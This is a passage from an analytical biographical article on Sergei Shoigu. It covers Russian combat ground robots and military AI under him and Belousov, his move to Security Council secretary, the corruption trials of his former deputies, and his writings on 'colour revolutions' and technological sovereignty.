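- The cannon fired late or failed to fire, and the vehicle had to stop before it could shoot.

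Anisimov also listed low autonomy as a general weakness of such vehicles, and expected unmanned ground systems to remain ineffective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. He worked for the ministry and had little reason to make its robot look worse than it was. Engineers may have fixed some of these faults by 2021, and Shoigu said in August that year that all the problems found in Syria were gone. Kohanets says the Uran-9 has a limited ability to find and engage enemies without manual direction. But even if it has that ability in theory, a vehicle that was out of control for an hour and a half was hardly ready to fight by itself.

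Shoigu had described something more modest in 2018. Bendett (2018), in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, took his answer at the March forum as a sign that remote-controlled vehicles were the priority and that real autonomy was "proving elusive". TASS's *Combat robots for Russian troops to go into serial production this year* (2018) shows that the phrase "remote-controlled" came from the man who asked the question, but Shoigu accepted it and replied that such warfare was already becoming a reality. In April 2021 he visited the Uran-9's factory at Nakhabino, outside Moscow, and promised more types of robot. TASS's *Russia's top brass to continue work on expanding family of combat robots* described the factory's products as chassis for "remote-controlled vehicles and mobile robots". Six weeks later he told his lecture audience that the robots could fight on their own.

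### Research centres, test units and factories

Under Shoigu the ministry built up its own staff to evaluate what industry offered. Its Main Research and Testing Centre of Robotics sets technical standards with manufacturers and tells them what soldiers need. Bendett thought this necessary because Russian firms, like American ones, tended to advertise a new weapon before anyone had shown it worked. The ministry also held an annual conference on the "robotization" of the forces. In December 2017 it tested the Nerekhta vehicle in winter conditions at a training centre in western Russia to find out where such a vehicle might fit among ordinary troops.

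The unit with 20 Uran-9s was another experiment. The ministry attached it to one of its research centres to work out tactics and later train operators for regular units. Eurasia Daily Monitor welcomed it as a step forward but not yet a breakthrough, because trees, buildings and bad weather can block the radio signals that control Russian robots, and an enemy can jam them. Some Russian analysts doubted that the Uran-9 was suited to a major war, arguing that artillery would destroy it.

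Shoigu was responsible for all this as minister, but many of the decisions and ideas came from others. The chief of the Ground Forces' main staff, Vasily Tonkoshurov, reported the plan for the robot unit to him, and Salyukov set out the trials for 2022. Borisov, then Shoigu's deputy, confirmed that the Uran-9 had been sent to Syria. The Nerekhta came from the Degtyarev arms factory and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state fund for defence technology. The same foundation leads work on the Marker, a ground vehicle for testing computer vision and autonomous driving, which makes it the project closest to the robots in Shoigu's lecture.

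In 2019 the ministry took over the Shturm robot tank project, which aimed to turn T-72s into unmanned vehicles for fighting in cities. In August 2021 it signed a contract with the tank maker Uralvagonzavod for the first prototype, according to Cranny-Evans. Three months earlier, Shoigu had said that the robots were no longer merely experimental.

Artificial intelligence may have mattered more in less publicized equipment, such as the Bylina, an automated electronic warfare system. According to press reports cited by Chatham House, it picks out enemy radios and radars, decides which to jam and with what, and sends the orders to jamming stations. Observers saw it in eastern Ukraine in 2018, and in 2020 the newspaper Izvestiya reported that the ministry planned to supply it to units by 2025. Experts quoted by the paper expected it to make electronic warfare 40–50% more efficient, but some Western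 specialists doubt that Russia can develop modern algorithms for it. Shoigu's January 2023 remarks about control and communications fit this use better than they fit combat robots.

Shoigu's own decisions are best documented for an inspection in April 2024, when he was shown more than 30 items from 18 firms. *Russian Defence Minister General of the Army Sergei Shoigu inspects compliance* (Russian Ministry of Defence, 2024) records his orders. He told the designers to put an evacuation vehicle into production immediately, ordered extra machine guns for another robot for use in assaults, and demanded more robotic supply carriers. Officials promised the first 30 carriers by the end of May. He also instructed his deputies to simplify the purchase of weapons that had passed tests in Ukraine. The press release does not record whether they did so, and he was no longer minister by the end of May.

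### Human control

In his reported remarks on robots and artificial intelligence, Shoigu spoke of robots mainly as a way to spare Russian soldiers. In April 2021, according to Karnozov's report from Nakhabino, he said that robots should assist or replace people in the most dangerous places, such as battlefields and minefields. He did not discuss the dangers of autonomous weapons, human control over them or limits on their use in these remarks, and no such statement by him turned up elsewhere, although he may have made one.

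Others in the Russian military did discuss human control. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021) found a widespread view that an operator should stay in the decision cycle, for both military and ethical reasons. Other Russian writers thought full autonomy was inevitable, partly because they believed the United States was pursuing it. *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (Marcinek and Han, 2023) concluded that Russia's leaders might accept fully autonomous weapons once they became technically feasible. Shoigu's lecture suggests that he would not have objected, since he presented robots that fight alone as an achievement.

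### Ground robots in Ukraine

The Uran-9 has played no known part in the war in Ukraine. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*, an account of a 2026 study by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, says that nobody has seen it at the front. StateWatch believes Russia's pre-war ground robots were mainly for show, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) also describes Russian work on them before 2022 as largely propaganda. Both sources are Ukrainian and have an interest in belittling Russian weapons, but their judgement agrees with Anisimov's 2018 findings.

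Russia now uses ground robots in large numbers. StateWatch identified 32 models and found at least 20 of them in combat in Ukraine and Russia's Kursk region. One of the best known is the Kuryer ("Courier"), which carries up to 200 kg and can tow a trailer. Janes reported in spring 2026 that Russian bloggers had shown versions with an automatic mortar and a North Korean rocket launcher, while the ministry's video showed one delivering supplies. An operator controls it remotely using a camera, much as with the Uran-9.

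The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, writes that the Kuryer's developers drew on experience with the earlier Uran-6 and Uran-9 in Syria. The main reason for using these robots is that small attack drones have made driving to the front extremely dangerous. According to razomua.media's *When an FPV drone costs more than logistics*, which also draws on StateWatch, production has moved from state arms factories to private companies and reached a mass scale between 2024 and 2026. Most of the growth therefore came after Shoigu had left the ministry.

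Ukrainian figures give a rough idea of how many Russian ground robots there are. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives that total for the year to late November, but also cites a separate count by Ukraine's General Staff of only 3,213 since 2022. The two figures cannot be counts of the same thing, and both come from Russia's enemy. Even the lower one is many times the "dozens" that Shoigu announced in August 2021.

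## Secretary of the Security Council since May 2024

On 12 May 2024 Putin gave the upper house of parliament his nominees for the defence and security ministries in his new term. Andrei Belousov, an economist and acting first deputy prime minister, would take over defence. Shoigu would replace Nikolai Patrushev as secretary of the Security Council, a post Patrushev had held for 16 years.

The president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, explained the change by saying that defence spending had reached 6.7% of GDP, not far below the 7.4% of the mid-1980s, and that Putin wanted a civilian who had managed the economics ministry well and would open the Defence Ministry to new ideas. This explanation was awkward for Shoigu because he had been announcing new weapons and robots for years.

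### Demotion, sideways move or reward

*Unplanned obsolescence*, Borisenko's article for Novaya Gazeta Europe, quotes four Russian commentators who disagreed about what had happened to Shoigu. The political analyst Fyodor Krasheninnikov called it a sideways move. He said Shoigu would stay close to the president, have a say in buying weapons and even keep an official plane. Krasheninnikov accepted that the arrest of Shoigu's deputy Timur Ivanov in April had something to do with the change. But he argued that if the Kremlin had wanted to destroy Shoigu, it would have arrested many more people, including Shoigu himself.

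The other three saw the move as a setback for him. The journalist Ksenia Sobchak called it "a big demotion" and said the Wagner mutiny had forced Putin to remove both Prigozhin and Shoigu. Prigozhin had died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny, while Shoigu was eased out of his post. The political scientist Abbas Gallyamov said that the Security Council had been "an empty shell" for most of its history, had gained influence from 2013 and would now go back to being a sinecure. Tatiana Stanovaya of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center saw it becoming a place for once-important people whom Putin could not drop altogether.

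Of the four, Krasheninnikov came closest to describing the post as a reward for loyalty when he said that Putin was showing that Shoigu personally would not be punished. Serdyukov also lost the ministry amid corruption cases, but Putin gave him no comparable office, which supports that reading. Shoigu had been useful to Putin since the Unity campaign of 1999 and had never challenged him.

Shoigu kept his rank, but the move was otherwise a demotion. He gave up the largest budget and organisation he had ever run, and his influence in the new post depends almost entirely on how often the president listens to him.

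### What the secretary can and cannot do

The president appoints the secretary, who reports directly to him. The secretary runs the council's staff, prepares its meetings, coordinates security policy between ministries and acts as the president's national security adviser. The council is an advisory body, and its decisions take effect only when the president, as chairman, approves them. The secretary commands no troops and has no budget for buying weapons. He can put a problem on the council's agenda, but ministers carry out the president's decisions.

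The importance of the job has therefore varied with its holder. Alexander Lebed, a popular general, lasted four months in 1996. Putin held it for just over four months in 1999, while also heading the Federal Security Service (FSB), and left it to become prime minister. Patrushev made it powerful, but much of that influence probably came from him rather than the office. He became a presidential aide after the reshuffle, and the Kremlin's *Meeting with Security Council members* (2026) shows him still attending a session on 10 July 2026, alongside Shoigu, Belousov and the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov.

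Peskov announced in May 2024 that Shoigu would also be deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinates the armed forces' orders with the factories, and said Shoigu was "deeply immersed in its work". Krasheninnikov inferred that Shoigu would effectively be in charge, because Putin, the chairman, does not deal with the commission himself. This probably overstates Shoigu's role, because Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, was already the commission's first deputy chairman, and Belousov's ministry signs the contracts.

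Shoigu's other duty concerns arms exports. War & Sanctions (2025), a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence, lists him as deputy chairman of the commission on military-technical cooperation with foreign countries. Military-technical cooperation is the official Russian term for the arms trade and related work. His entry, updated on 24 February 2025, also lists the Military-Industrial Commission post. It is uncertain whether he still holds either role at the end of 2026.

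He remains secretary. On 2 December 2026 Vedomosti used that title for him in reporting his view that NATO lost its reason to exist once the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The cases against his deputies

In May 2024, Krasheninnikov made a prediction that has held up well. He said Belousov had no ties to the Defence Ministry and could clear out its "crooks" with a clean conscience. He expected that the state would present this as a purge and that nobody would implicate Shoigu.

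Investigators arrested Timur Ivanov, the deputy minister who oversaw military construction, in April 2024, while Shoigu was still minister. They accused him of taking large bribes in connection with work for the ministry. On 1 July 2025 the Moscow City Court sentenced him to 13 years in a separate case, for embezzling about 4.1 billion roubles. Most of that money came from a bank, and the rest from the purchase of ferries for the crossing to Crimea. Investigators arrested two more of Shoigu's former deputies, Dmitry Bulgakov and Pavel Popov, in the summer of 2024.

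Ruslan Tsalikov was much closer to Shoigu. He had worked under him at the Emergencies Ministry, in the Moscow Oblast government and at the Defence Ministry, where he became first deputy minister. He lost that post after Shoigu left. Police detained him in March 2026. On 19 November a Moscow district court sentenced him to ten years in a high-security penal colony for embezzlement, money laundering and bribery, according to Meduza's *Russia's former deputy defense minister gets 10 years for corruption* (2026). The prosecutor had asked for 18 years.

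The case was about soldiers' clothing, for which Tsalikov was responsible at the ministry. The newspaper Kommersant reports that the court found him guilty of embezzling almost 6.6 billion roubles, about $80 million, from these supplies, of laundering part of the money and of taking two bribes. The court also fined him 500 million roubles. Meduza adds that the court awarded the ministry 6.5 billion roubles in damages.

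Investigators said the scheme ran through Voentorg, the ministry's largest supplier, and named its former head, Vladimir Pavlov, as the other organiser. Voentorg signed 12 contracts with the ministry between 2019 and 2023, and companies belonging to a group of businessmen delivered the goods. Prosecutors first accused Tsalikov of organising a criminal community, the most serious charge, but withdrew it in their closing arguments. Tsalikov denied any wrongdoing and told Kommersant's reporter before the verdict that punishment is for when there is something to punish.

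Neither Kommersant nor Meduza mentions any charge against Shoigu. The judge held the trial behind closed doors and finished it in a little over two months, so outsiders cannot tell whether any evidence concerned Shoigu. He does bear political responsibility, because all 12 contracts date from his time as minister and he had kept Tsalikov with him through three posts.

### Belousov takes over military artificial intelligence

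Belousov, who succeeded Shoigu as defence minister, also took up the subject of combat robots. Three months into the job, he opened the Army-2024 arms exhibition. Shoigu had praised robots with neural networks at an earlier one. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that Belousov named four conditions for winning a modern war: advanced weapons, trained people, a command system that uses artificial intelligence, and new tactics built around drones and robots.

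Belousov became more specific in December 2025, at the ministry's annual board meeting. According to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025), he said that deliveries of unmanned systems with "artificial intelligence elements" had begun that year and would grow exponentially in 2026. He described two functions, automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation. This claim is narrower and more believable than Shoigu's in May 2021 that robots could fight on their own. But like Shoigu in February 2024, Belousov did not specify models or quantities.

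In June 2026 he told war correspondents that Russia was developing air defences based on artificial intelligence and would have results in November. According to MercoPress' *Russia says it is developing AI-based air defense systems* (2026), he said that mobile groups with small interceptor drones were already in use, as were tablets that connected platoon and vehicle commanders to radars and command posts. Ukrainian drones were by then attacking military and industrial sites deep inside Russia, so the ministry had urgent reason to want faster detection.

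Belousov has also told graduates of the military academies that "behind every algorithm and machine, there is a human being", TASS reported. He was explaining why officers still need to know how to lead people, and he set no rule about human control of weapons or who may decide to fire them.

### Shoigu's part in artificial intelligence policy

At the end of December 2025, Putin met the Security Council's permanent members, and the first agenda item was how to develop artificial intelligence for national security and defence. Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) reports that Putin addressed Belousov when he introduced the item. The secretary prepares such meetings, so Shoigu's staff presumably worked on this one, but Shoigu's own contribution is unclear.

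The Kremlin also announced that week that the state armament programme for 2027–2036 would make wide use of artificial intelligence, with nuclear forces, space systems and air defence among the priorities, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*. Shoigu may influence the programme through the Military-Industrial Commission, but the defence ministry will spend the money.

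In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission to coordinate the development of artificial intelligence across the government, the central bank and the regions. Its chairmen are Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy head of Putin's staff. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* names ten people, including Belousov, Bortnikov and the head of the state bank Sberbank. Shoigu is not one of them, though the full membership may be longer. His absence would be significant because the commission's tasks include analysing the "key risks and threats" of the technology and coordinating measures against them, which is close to the Security Council's own work.

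On 10 July 2026, Shoigu and Patrushev attended a Security Council session on threats to Russia's information security from new technologies. A week later, Vedomosti reported that the council had discussed using artificial intelligence to forecast threats to national security.

### "Colour revolutions"

Shoigu now talks about artificial intelligence mainly as something foreigners might use against Russia and its friends. His fullest statement is an article on "colour revolutions" that Izvestia (2026) published on 18 June.

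Journalists first used the term for mass protests that brought down governments after disputed elections, such as Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 and Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004. In *Manufactured Threat*, a study for the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, Bjeloš (2026) argues that the term has since become a tool of authoritarian control. Serbia's rulers, borrowing heavily from Russia, use it to present protest as foreign subversion.

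Shoigu uses it in this later sense. He defines a colour revolution as a set of actions, coordinated from abroad, to overthrow an unwanted government and take away a state's sovereignty without using armed forces. He describes three stages:

- Preparation, lasting from a few months to five years. The organisers build up a protest movement, win over part of the elite and spread discontent, mainly through accusations of corruption.
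- The active phase, lasting from a few weeks to three years. Coordinated demonstrations and the seizure of government buildings are meant to force the government out, while foreign states add threats and sanctions.
- Consolidation. The victorious opposition sets up a new system of government and seeks international recognition.

His evidence is a long list of protests, from Tunisia in 2010 to Nepal and Serbia in 2025. He cites no documents, intercepts or testimony to show that foreigners directed any of them. He says the number of Western-linked organisations in Serbia has doubled in ten years to 38,000. In a country of under seven million people, that figure is almost certainly a count of all registered associations. He links the Bangladeshi unrest of 2024 to election results, although it began as a student protest against job quotas.

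Shoigu also contradicts himself. Near the beginning he writes that a colour revolution is possible only in countries that are democratic by Western standards, but at the end he writes that no state is immune, whatever its political system. One of his main examples is Belarus in 2020, where Lukashenko had been in power for 26 years. Since Shoigu counts both successful and failed protests as colour revolutions, hardly any outcome could prove him wrong.

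The protests in Serbia, which Shoigu treats as a current case, have a simpler explanation. They began after a railway station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people, which many Serbs blamed on corruption. Detector Media's *Fake*, a Ukrainian fact-check of a similar claim by Russia's foreign intelligence service, found no evidence that the European Union was organising the protests. Ukrainian fact-checkers are not neutral about Russia, but the burden of proof is on Shoigu, and he offers none. He does admit that mistakes by a country's own leaders help the organisers, and that corruption scandals and economic crises often set off protests.

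In one paragraph on artificial intelligence, Shoigu writes that people seeking to change governments want to use it to process large amounts of data about a country, find the weak points of its ruling elite and draft detailed plans for intervention. He says it could also work out people's connections, political views and psychological traits, so that propaganda can target particular groups. Much of this is technically possible, and any government, including Russia's, could do it. But Shoigu names no system, agency or country that has done this. His concrete examples of technology in protests are much more ordinary: messaging apps, unregistered phones, Starlink satellite terminals and cryptocurrency.

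Shoigu had written about potential and intentions, but Vesti, a state broadcaster's website, then made the claim stronger, reporting in its headline that the West had "begun to actively use" artificial intelligence for colour revolutions. Shoigu made the modest recommendation that Russia and friendly countries monitor such threats and share their experience of countering them.

Shoigu alleged foreign interference before he took an interest in this use of the technology. In a May 2025 article, he accused Western intelligence services of a large subversive campaign against Russia and described sanctions as a way to stir up public anger, according to TASS's *Western intelligence agencies launch large-scale subversive ops against Russia* (2025).

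### Dependence on foreign systems

His other theme is the risk of relying on technology controlled by others. Interfax (2026) reported that on 27 May 2026 he said Russia could not depend on foreign digital solutions because this was a matter of national security. He was following the president's line. A month earlier, Putin had demanded that Russian developers build and train their own foundation models (large general-purpose systems on which other applications run) without foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026).

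On 9 November 2026 Shoigu spoke at the annual meeting of security council secretaries from the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. According to RIA Novosti, he said Western technical systems, including digital ones, could deprive a country of its sovereignty in vital areas of government and the economy. "Put simply, infrastructure can be switched off in an instant," he said. He asked the other governments not to allow projects that would harm their sovereignty.

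This warning is better supported than the one about colour revolutions. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western software and cloud companies withdrew from Russia or cut off many of their customers there, and Russian firms had to find replacements quickly. At the same meeting, Vedomosti reported, Shoigu described Rassvet, a Russian alternative to Western satellite internet systems, as fully protected. A neighbouring country that chose Rassvet over Starlink would still depend on a foreign operator, and Moscow could switch the service off.
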